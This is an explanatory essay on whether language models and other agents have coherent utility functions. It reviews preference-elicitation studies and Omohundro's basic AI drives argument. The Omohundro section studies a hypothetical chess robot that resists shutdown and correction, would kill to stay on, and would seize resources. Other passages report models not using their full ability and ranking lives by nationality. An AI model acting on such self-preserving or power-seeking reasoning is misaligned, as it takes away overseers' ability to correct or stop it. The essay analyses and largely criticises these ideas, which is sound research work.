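A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Companies then train the models behind chatbots to follow instructions and give helpful answers. These models are far more general than AlphaGo or the CoinRun agent, since the same network can translate a letter, fix a bug or plan a holiday. They can also answer questions about what they prefer, so researchers can ask them about far more outcomes than they could offer a cat. The answers fit a single utility function surprisingly well, but it is much less clear whether this function affects anything else a model does.

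### A ranking of five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible events. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary.

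Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues used a formula in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average. This approach is called Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose that lower poverty has mean 1.0 and variance 0.36, while the kayak has mean 0.2 and variance 0.28. The means differ by 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the formula predicts that the model will choose lower poverty 84% of the time. If the means differed by 1.6, the prediction would be 98%.

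The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's answers and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences also became rarer with size, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Random answers would produce them in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular.

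Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The value they gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the chances themselves, as with the result of an election. Mazeika and colleagues then asked the models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

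A system can rank things consistently without having any of them as a goal. Kitchen scales can rank 500 objects by weight without any circular rankings, because they give each object one number. A language model may similarly have learned from its training text to score events by how good or bad people consider them, and may answer by comparing two scores. It would then have a utility function in the descriptive sense, one that predicts its answers, but none of the outcomes would have to be its goal. Probes that read a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, and did so better in larger models. This suggests that something like these scores exists inside the network, but a probe alone can't show that the model uses them to choose.

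The fitted numbers also give exchange rates between very different things. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If a is 1 for two countries, but b is higher by 2.3 for the first, one life there is worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This method implies that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. The result is alarming if the ranking guides what the model does, but matters much less if it is only a pattern in one-letter answers.

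### Order, wording and the chance to abstain

GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, each ranked outcomes in much the same way across seven languages, and when the questions contained typing errors, used different labels for the options, or came in the middle of a long programming task.

The order of the options mattered more. In close comparisons, GPT-4o often chose A and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and doing so helped the fitted utilities predict new answers. This improvement suggests that the preference for a letter has little to do with the outcomes. The model may be indifferent, or it may default to a letter when the comparison is difficult.

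*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids the randomness of repeated answers by recording the scores a network gives to its possible answers. It still finds that the models' preferences depend on how the options are presented. The evidence on preferences about time is also mixed. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and another sum later followed a smooth curve like the one that describes people's choices, but Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the Qwen3 models more closely and found that they lacked the stable preferences people show when choosing between sooner and later rewards.

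Forcing a model to choose may also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when they chose between two values in the abstract and when they chose between two actions in dilemmas where the values conflicted. When the models could also answer that they preferred both equally or that it depends, they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons.

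How closely the two rankings matched depended on when the models could abstain. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could abstain from the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could abstain in both settings.

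The rise to 0.7 suggests that some models have firm priorities, which were obscured when the models had to choose even where their preference was weak. The fall is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers when they ranked the values, which sometimes left few decisive answers. But the neutral answers are also evidence, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires that an agent can compare any two options. A model that answers "it depends" has not ranked the two values in general. It might still rank every outcome, just as a person who only wants to prevent suffering could think that the importance of privacy depends on the case.

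### Do models work for what they prefer?

A rat passes the devaluation test if it works less for a food that has become less attractive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a comparable test on seven language models. They first fitted each model's utilities for policies and for saving animals of various species and people of various countries and religions. These utilities correctly predicted about 94% of new comparisons.

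The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Their instructions described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model worked once for an outcome it ranked high and once for an outcome it ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the outcomes. In other trials, the researchers varied the instructions.

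| First version of the instructions | Second version | How often the first version's work won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to try hard | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is close to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so if the models worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly, the average effect was small.

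An agent with a utility function might try equally hard in both cases if it prefers either outcome to nothing and has no reason to save effort. But such an agent would already have been doing its best, so the appeal to try hard should not have improved its work. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor would pay. They produced worse work for harmful outcomes, so they didn't entirely ignore the stated consequences, but training against harmful requests could have caused the worse work without any weighing of outcomes.

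A model's preferences may affect what it recommends more than how well it performs. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

Language models' moves in strategic games can also differ from what their answers suggest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in tasks designed to measure their preferences with their moves in games. The tasks suggested more concern for others and for the environment, but in the games the models favoured their own payoff more strongly than those preferences predicted. Part of the difference may come from how well a model plans, since two players with the same priorities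 can make different moves if only one of them thinks ahead.

A model's answers about its preferences may not even be about that particular model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests how well models predict their own behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Asking about capable AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself. These questions were about behaviour rather than values, but a model might also answer questions about its preferences from general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

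### Ability and effort

Urging the models to try hard improved their work, so they had not been fully using their abilities. Everitt and colleagues (2025) base a measure of goal-directedness on this kind of gap between ability and performance. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they first estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculate the best behaviour those abilities would allow. The further the model falls short of this, the less readily it uses its abilities for the task.

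The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell or only a mild interest in cheese. Everitt and colleagues' method is designed to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model can look up the price of any hotel and always find the lowest number in a list. If a user asks for the cheapest of ten hotels, the model should get it right every time. If it looks up only five hotels and picks the cheapest of those, it will be right about half the time, and a lack of ability can't explain the failures.

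However, the user supplies the goal in such a test. A perfect score would show that a model fully applies its relevant abilities to what someone asks it to do, but not which outcomes, if any, it would pursue without being asked.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's choice is better evidence of a preference if the model then has to carry out what it chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models in this way, including newer ones such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length, and the difference was larger in more capable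 models.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain some of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The researchers had no access to the models from before this training, so they could not check where the preferences came from.

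More capable models had fewer circular preferences among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of circles. This agrees with the trend in *Utility Engineering*, although Wang and colleagues report that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only moderate coherence. Some of the trend may come from weaker models' tendency to pick whichever option is in a certain position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation for questions weakened slightly to −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For tasks from various occupations, the correlation without these models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

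Wang and colleagues prefer to keep these models in the analysis, because preferences that depend on position are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would call the same behaviour indifference. A model that always picks A could therefore have a good utility function on Mazeika's interpretation and be among the least coherent on Wang's. One way to decide between the interpretations would be to improve one option slightly. An indifferent model should take the better option wherever it appears, while a model with a habit of picking A should often keep picking A.

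Wang and colleagues also told the models that they had free time. When the models could write about anything, another language model classified 84% of their essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common subjects. When the models had a command line and web access, their choices differed more. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical images. More capable models did more in each session.

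These activities seem more like expressions of taste than attempts to bring about a preferred state of the world. A model that ranks lower poverty above a kayak could have used its free time to look for ways to reduce poverty. But each session lasted at most ten turns, which left little room for such a project. A model told it has free time may also reasonably take this as an instruction to do something for its own sake.

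### When the same model fails in different ways

A system whose behaviour varies greatly from one attempt to the next may not be pursuing any stable goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether language models make consistent mistakes, as they might if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or different mistakes each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

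error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around the average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums cover all the questions in a set.

Suppose two coding programs each face ten automatic tests, and each fails two per attempt on average. Program A always fails the same two, while program B has a 20% chance of failing each test.

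| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 2 × 1² = 2 | 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 |
| Variance | 0 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Total error | 2 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

If program B improves until it has a 10% chance of failing each test, its error halves, but its error-incoherence rises to 0.9. Higher error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a program is worse, or even that its results vary more.

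Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took when repairing software. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally successful.

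Longer reasoning may accompany inconsistent errors without causing them, since a model that is unsure about a question may both think for longer and give scattered answers. When Hägele and colleagues allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that extra thinking does not make errors less consistent. Averaging several attempts also lowered error-incoherence, because it reduced the variance without changing the bias.

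As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as consistent or became less so, though this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced both kinds of error, but bias fell much faster than variance. This matters for goals because a system that pursues an outcome should correct its own mistakes, as a cat changes its route when something blocks the way. A network can copy the usual steps towards a target without being good at recovering when it strays from them.

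### Varied errors and contradictory preferences

Variance in errors is different from inconsistency in preferences. A coding agent may try a different repair on every attempt but always aim to pass the same tests, in which case its errors have high variance but its preferences do not conflict. The worms that preferred three smells in a circle held each of those preferences reliably. A language model with the same pattern would show little variance in its choices, but no utility function over the three options would fit them.

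Consistent errors don't prove that a system has the wrong goal. The Go program KataGo repeatedly loses games involving rings of stones, but these losses seem to come from a biased estimate rather than from its written objective.

The safety questions come closer to testing preferences. Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every attempt to one question about being disconnected, so it had no firm stated preference there. Hägele and colleagues measured variance in open-ended answers by turning each answer into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, so some of that variance may come from differences in wording.

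Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue this partly on the theoretical ground that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed objective. This shows that optimisers are unlikely to arise by accident. It doesn't show how often training produces them, because training can find very rare behaviours, such as playing Go well.

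Most of the tasks also had a known right answer, and the researchers believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They acknowledge that if the training objective is wrong, consistent errors could become the main kind of error as models improve.

### A utility function, a role or a series of tasks?

Language models may be developing an overall utility function. This would explain why their answers fit a single ranking better as they become more capable, and why their open answers often agree with that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small Llama model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%, and it still named its highest-utility option in open questions almost as often as before (30% of cases, down from 37%). The ranking and the open answers therefore seem to be connected. But if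 the ranking determined everything a model does, it should also have affected the work in Zhou and Ackerman's competition.

The preferences may instead belong to a role that the model plays. Mazeika and colleagues had one language model answer as various American politicians, changing only the name in the prompt. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. If each set of answers revealed the network's own overall utility function, the network would have a different one for every politician.

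*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examines the internal activity behind such changes in two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. It identifies a pattern of activity that tracks a model's preferences as they shift across prompts and situations. A network could therefore use the same internal signal for "preferred" while the role determines which options receive it. This signal would be a utility representation in the internal sense, but its content would change with the role.

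But the prompt can't supply the whole role. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions, its choices in the dilemmas often matched the ranking less well than before. And nobody told Wang and colleagues' models to avoid tedious work. Training may give a model a default character with its own tastes, although a dislike of tedious work is a strange trait for a character meant to be a helpful assistant.

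On a third reading, models have goals for particular tasks, but these goals don't combine into a stable overall goal. A model repairing software may have the goal of passing the tests and no interest in the software afterwards. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's results well, because the models responded to appeals about the task but not to whether winning would bring about something they ranked high. The dislike of tedious work seems compatible with this reading even though it affects many tasks, because a widespread taste is not in itself a ranking of world states. A cat's urge to stalk also appears in many situations, and Leyhausen explained it without an overall goal.

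For the models tested so far, the second and third readings together fit better than the first. Training and the prompt supply a character and a task, and the model pursues the task with varying effort and reliability. An overall utility function would become more plausible if a model gave up some success at its assigned task for an outcome it ranked highly, and did so at the same rate regardless of its role or the task's wording. Zhou and Ackerman looked for a simpler effect and didn't find it. But their models only wrote short texts, and a model working for hours with tools would have many more opportunities to act on such a preference.

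## A chess robot in the world: does generality bring an overall utility function?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully, because it would resist being switched off. AlphaGo showed no such resistance when it played its matches. Unlike AlphaGo, Omohundro's robot can act in the world as well as on a board, and its goal also covers the world. If gaining the ability to act in the world also gave a system a goal that covers the world, then making a system more general would be enough to give it an overall utility function.

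*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it ranks that future very low and looks for ways to prevent it. If it expects the person to keep trying, it has a reason to kill them, since its utility function doesn't penalize murder. More computing power and money for chess tutors would help it win, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

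Nobody programs this robot to protect itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarizes the argument: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you are switched off, you should try to stay on.

This reasoning works for the robot he describes, but it is less clear which other systems resemble that robot. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) claims that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would develop such drives, whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University blog, interprets the argument as being about existing kinds of AI. On that reading, it should apply to an ordinary chess program.

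### Does a program have only the aims its design gives it?

*No Basic AI Drives*, a post on LessWrong, argues that intelligence is only a potential, and that a system won't use it to protect or improve itself unless its makers give it a reason to. If someone told an AI to reach Africa but not when or how, it might simply wait for continental drift to take it there, which people would find stupid only because they are impatient.

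One commenter replies that even a tiny risk of breaking down makes waiting a mistake. Suppose the AI gets 100 units of utility for being in Africa and has a 0.00001% chance of breaking down each year. Each year's delay lowers its expected utility by 0.00001 units, so it should leave now if it gains nothing by waiting. If the drift took 50 million years, its chance of surviving the wait would be less than 1%. Another commenter suggests that an AI with unlimited patience might begin by protecting itself and Africa from meteorites. Nobody has to program the AI to hurry in the first case or to defend itself in the second.

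The post is therefore wrong to suggest that makers have to specify how a system should reach its goal. Chess programmers don't tell their programs how to reach checkmate either. But these replies assume an AI that works out how its actions affect an outcome in the world. In the same discussion, a defender of the post accepts that a full expected utility maximiser with a detailed goal might have these drives, but doubts that anyone would build one by accident. One critic then agrees to limit the claim to general AI, since simple systems such as traffic lights don't refine their goals.

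### What a chess program lacks

A chess program would need four additions before Omohundro's argument applied to it:

1. A model of the world beyond the board. An ordinary program represents pieces and rules, but not plugs or people.
2. Itself in that model. A program could know that pulling a plug stops a certain computer without knowing that this computer chooses its own moves.
3. Actions that affect the world. A program that can only make legal chess moves can't guard a plug, however well it understands electricity.
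4. An objective defined over the world. A program that foresees its own shutdown has no reason to prevent it if its objective gives the same score either way.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world, which already includes some of these. He also assumes that the system can predict some of the effects of its actions. On the fourth, he warns that the objective has to refer to games that really take place. If the objective is to increase a number in memory that counts wins, the robot can change the number without playing any chess.

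Getting better at chess provides none of the four. A language model with access to a command line comes close to having the first three, because it has learned about computers and off switches from text and can run programs. But even a robot with all four may have little reason to protect itself. If its objective is only to win the current game, it has a reason to stop someone unplugging it during the game, but not afterward. Omohundro's robot still has a reason after the game because he defined its objective as winning as many games as possible.

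*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophy paper about AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess, calls a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. Hunger is productive in a rabbit because, once the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, hunger gives it a desire to eat the salad. According to the paper, AlphaZero's only desire is to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position, and this can produce only desires to make particular moves. If AlphaZero wanted to win matches and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

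The paper concludes that a narrow system can't turn itself into a general agent just by getting better at its task. This is a good reason to doubt that a chess program would start trying to stop people from unplugging it. However, the paper accepts that outside forces such as programmers and natural selection can provide wider desires, so the conclusion doesn't cover a system that engineers train on more and more tasks. AlphaZero's desires are also hard to confirm from its behaviour. A program that doesn't know people exist, and has no way to talk to them, won't invite them to play even if its objective is to win matches.

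### Objectives that agree on every move

Suppose a Go program can choose between three moves, which give it an 80%, 60% and 30% chance of winning. Whichever move it plays, there is an 80% chance that its operators will leave it on after the game, in which case it will win 500 more games. The last column of the table adds an option that no Go program has, which is to spend time disabling its off switch. This would guarantee that it stays on but lower its chance of winning this game to 70%.

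| Objective | Move A | Move B | Move C | Disable the switch, then play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win this game | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Win as many games as possible, ever | 400.8 | 400.6 | 400.3 | 500.7 |
| Win this game and stay on | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Win this game and be switched off | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |

The numbers are expected utilities. In the first two rows, each win counts as 1, and in the last two, the program gets 1 only if both conditions hold.

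If the program can only choose a move, A is best for all four objectives, because the moves affect only its chance of winning this game. The rest of the world either adds the same amount to each move's score or multiplies each score by the same factor, so adding global poverty or tomorrow's weather to the objective wouldn't change any move. The last two objectives treat the off switch in opposite ways, but we couldn't tell them apart from any record of the program's games.

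AlphaGo's choices don't show whether it only wants to win the current game. Its moves might have some effect outside the game, since a quick win could leave time for another game and a bad loss could persuade DeepMind to switch it off. AlphaGo ignores such effects, but it can't represent later games at all, so this doesn't show that it is indifferent to them.

AlphaGo's code doesn't settle the matter either. Its scoring rule applies only to the game. It doesn't give everything else a value of zero, which would mean that AlphaGo was indifferent to it.

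A goal in a narrow domain can therefore be extended to the whole world in countless ways, and AlphaGo's code and play fit all of them equally well. We can call this the extension problem. It is the best argument that only a general agent can have an overall utility function, because only a general agent makes choices that depend on which extension it has. For example, a program that could disable its switch would do so under the second and third objectives in the table, but would play move A under the first and fourth.

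### More options, but still no single ranking

If we saw a robot disable its switch, two of the four objectives would still fit. To separate them, we could offer the robot ten later wins in exchange for losing this game. It should accept if it wants as many wins as possible, and refuse if it wants to win this game and stay on. But many other utility functions would still fit its behavior, because they differ only on choices the robot has never faced. They might differ on whether a win against a child counts, or a win by a copy of the robot. Omohundro notes that the value of making copies depends on exactly how the goal is formulated.

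Under ideal conditions, behaviour can reveal much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that researchers who know how an environment works can try to infer an agent's reward function from its best policy, but they can determine it fully only if they know that policy across several environments. This supports the claim about generality, since AlphaGo has only one environment. But real agents make mistakes, and once we allow for them, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns. We can't rule out that a robot that keeps winning wants to lose and plans very badly.

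A general agent may also lack a complete ranking of outcomes. Suppose a robot values both winning tournaments and teaching children chess, but can't compare a tournament win with a good lesson. When it has to choose, it does whichever comes up first. Adding a small prize to the tournament would lead an indifferent robot to choose the tournament, but it may not change what this robot does, because the robot still can't compare the two. No single utility function over the two outcomes will then represent its preferences.

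AlphaGo never has this difficulty, because it can compare any two moves by their chance of winning. An agent with a wider range of options faces more comparisons that nothing has settled. Omohundro recognises that a robot with goals for both chess and draughts would have to decide how to weigh them. He expects a system to find consistent weights because circular preferences would make it waste resources. But an agent with gaps in its ranking need not have circular preferences, and it can avoid obvious losses by remembering what it has given up and never accepting anything worse.

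An agent may also care about its own conduct. Suppose a chess robot could win by moving a piece while its opponent looks away, then delete its memory of cheating. The world would end up almost the same as if the robot had won honestly. If it still refuses to cheat, it is ranking histories rather than world states. Such a robot could be completely consistent and able to act almost anywhere, yet have no overall utility function.

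### What a general agent has to know

Although generality doesn't guarantee a ranking of outcomes, it does require knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that is competent at enough simple goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof uses three definitions:

- An environment has a finite number of states. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, and there is some way to get from any state to any other.
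- A goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. They can also be alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.
- An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action.

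The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a depth of n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest possible P(success)

This condition is called a regret bound, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 81% of the time.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and looking only at its first action. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot this goal: press a red button and then get the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then get it open more than k times.

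1. When k is 6, the robot has a 65% chance of opening the door more than six times, so it presses blue.
2. When k is 7, it has a 62% chance of opening the door at most seven times, so it presses red.
3. The experimenter sees the robot switch at 7 and estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65.

With 1,000 pushes, a perfect robot would switch at 700, and the estimate would be 0.6995. The robot doesn't have to push the door, because the experimenter only needs to know which button it would press. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

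A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. For N pushes and a true probability p, the proof limits the error to

√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

With 1,000 pushes and a δ of 0.9, the error is at most 0.046. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long sequences must have an accurate model. An agent that only pursues goals for the next step doesn't need one, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

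Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals up to a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps to 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. These agents already planned with a learned model, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a model, but not that agents built without one would acquire one. The evidence that they would is the proof, which doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly see and doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

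### A model without a goal of its own

The agents in this theorem receive their goals as an input. The door robot's instructions treat both ways of succeeding as equally good, so it presses whichever button is more likely to succeed. Its choice shows what it expects the door to do, but not whether it prefers the door open. To meet the regret bound, it has to be as ready to keep the door shut as to open it. The theorem doesn't specify what the robot would do without a goal.

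The theorem guarantees only a model of the agent's surroundings, the first of the four things that a chess program lacks. It doesn't guarantee an objective defined over the world. It also doesn't cover permanent shutdown, which Omohundro's robot would try hardest to avoid, because an agent switched off for good can't reach any other state.

Some participants in online discussions of AI safety expect AI to develop towards agents of this kind. They call an AI "goal-complete" if it can accept any goal and choose actions that steer the future towards it. They compare this development with the history of computing. Early arcade machines had circuits that could play only one game, but later ones ran software on general-purpose chips, and now even toothbrushes contain such chips. On this view, AlphaGo is like an early arcade machine, and general systems that accept a description of any goal will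 replace programs like it.

Critics object that no system can be good at every goal. Most conceivable goals would specify the position of every atom in the universe, and averaged over all of them, no strategy does better than acting at random. Defenders reply that they mean a broad range of goals that people might care about. That is reasonable, but it makes goal-completeness a matter of degree. Goal-completeness also depends on how quickly and reliably a system has to succeed, since a system that acts at random may reach any given goal eventually. The regret bound gives a precise standard for reliability, though only in simple environments.

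Another critic, an engineer, doubts that general systems will replace narrow ones. Engineers often choose a basic chip over a small computer because the chip is cheaper and more reliable, and they might restrict a general AI to a single task for the same reasons. Defenders expect general systems to outperform narrow ones, which would give engineers a reason to accept the extra complexity.

Whoever is right about this, a goal-complete AI need not have an overall utility function. Two copies with the same knowledge and abilities could be given opposite goals, one to win chess games and the other to lose them. Most instructions also wouldn't rank most outcomes. A request to book a table for Friday doesn't determine how much money, privacy or electricity the booking is worth. If someone told the AI to win as many chess games as possible over all time, and it took this literally, it would become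 much like Omohundro's robot.

The claim that only general agents have overall utility functions is partly right. A system needs a wide range of options before its behaviour can distinguish one ranking of world states from another, but having those options doesn't give it a ranking. Nor does a system need them to have a ranking internally. An engineer could write a complete ranking of world states into a Go program and make it choose its moves by that ranking. If the ranking favoured winning and the moves affected nothing outside the game, the program would have an overall utility function in the internal sense, but it would play exactly like one built only to win the current game.

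## How the cases compare, and whether goals grow with intelligence

A cat has some of the abilities that goal-directed behaviour requires and AlphaGo has others, so there is no single answer to which of them is more goal-directed. Ngo lists six traits of a highly goal-directed system:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
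- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo treats each trait as a matter of degree and doesn't claim the list is complete. He thinks a calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator shows a little consequentialism when it sends drivers around a traffic jam. He uses "coherence" to mean more than having preferences that don't contradict each other. A company whose departments work against each other lacks it, even if each department's preferences are consistent. The table calls this trait "unity" to distinguish it from consistency of preferences.

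The last column of the table covers a language model that uses tools such as a command line. A dagger (†) marks an entry that is a judgement. The other entries are based on experiments or, for AlphaGo, on its published design, though choosing between "some" and "high" is always partly a matter of opinion.

| Trait | Worm | Wasp | Rat | Cat | AlphaGo | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
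| Self-awareness | Low†: no sign of it | Low†: no clear test | Some: knows that pressing brings food | Some†: learns what opens a door | None: models only the board | Some†: predicts its own behaviour poorly |
| Planning | None†: reacts to smell and taste | Low†: mostly fixed steps | Some: predicts what a press will bring | Some: takes the shorter detour | High: searches many continuations | High†: writes and revises plans |
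| Consequentialism | Low†: turns back when food gets worse | Low†: one step may trigger the next | Some: works less for spoiled food | Some†: may want the chase itself | High: scores moves by chance of winning | Some†: pursues the task it is given |
| Scale | Low†: food within reach | Low†: feeds future young, probably by instinct | Low†: rewards within minutes | Low†: little sign of planning for tomorrow | Low: the current game only | Medium†: tasks that last for hours |
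| Unity | Some: one smell disrupts the response to another | High†: one routine at a time | Some: illness changes one step but not another | Some†: urges interrupt each other | High: one score guides the search | Some†: varies with role and attempt |
| Flexibility | Some: learns which food is better | Low: some wasps escape the loop | Some: adapts until a habit forms | Some: finds detours but pulls the wrong string | High, but only in Go | High†: many tasks, uneven reliability |

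No ordering of the columns makes the ratings rise from left to right in every row, because AlphaGo rates above the cat in planning and below it in self-awareness. The language-model ratings are the least secure because they depend on the model, its instructions and its tools. Among the animals, the rat's ratings have the best experimental support, but most of it comes from lever-pressing experiments.

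### Are simple animals easier to fit?

According to chaosmage, the less intelligent an organism is, the better a utility function fits it. People have countless local customs, and chimpanzee troops have dozens. Someone who knows a particular cat can predict fairly well what it will do on an ordinary day. Earthworms follow nutrients and occasionally mate. Chaosmage suggests that a complete computer model of the bacterium *E. coli* would give us its utility function "to the last decimal point".

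The bacterium is a poor example, because a simulation predicts what the bacterium will do next but need not rank outcomes, whereas a utility function must. A utility function that rewarded whatever the simulation predicted would be as trivial as the twitching robot's.

In reply to chaosmage, Oscar_Cunningham argues that simple organisms are predictable for other reasons, and gives the digger wasp as an example. An animal that followed a fixed routine would be predictable without having a goal. Real wasps are less rigid than the well-known story suggests, but the argument holds as long as such an animal is possible. People, by contrast, can consider several plans and choose the one they prefer, which Oscar_Cunningham thinks is much closer to having a utility function. They are harder to predict because an observer has to reproduce their reasoning, which would be true whether or not they had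 a utility function.

Chaosmage's claim runs together three properties that can vary separately:

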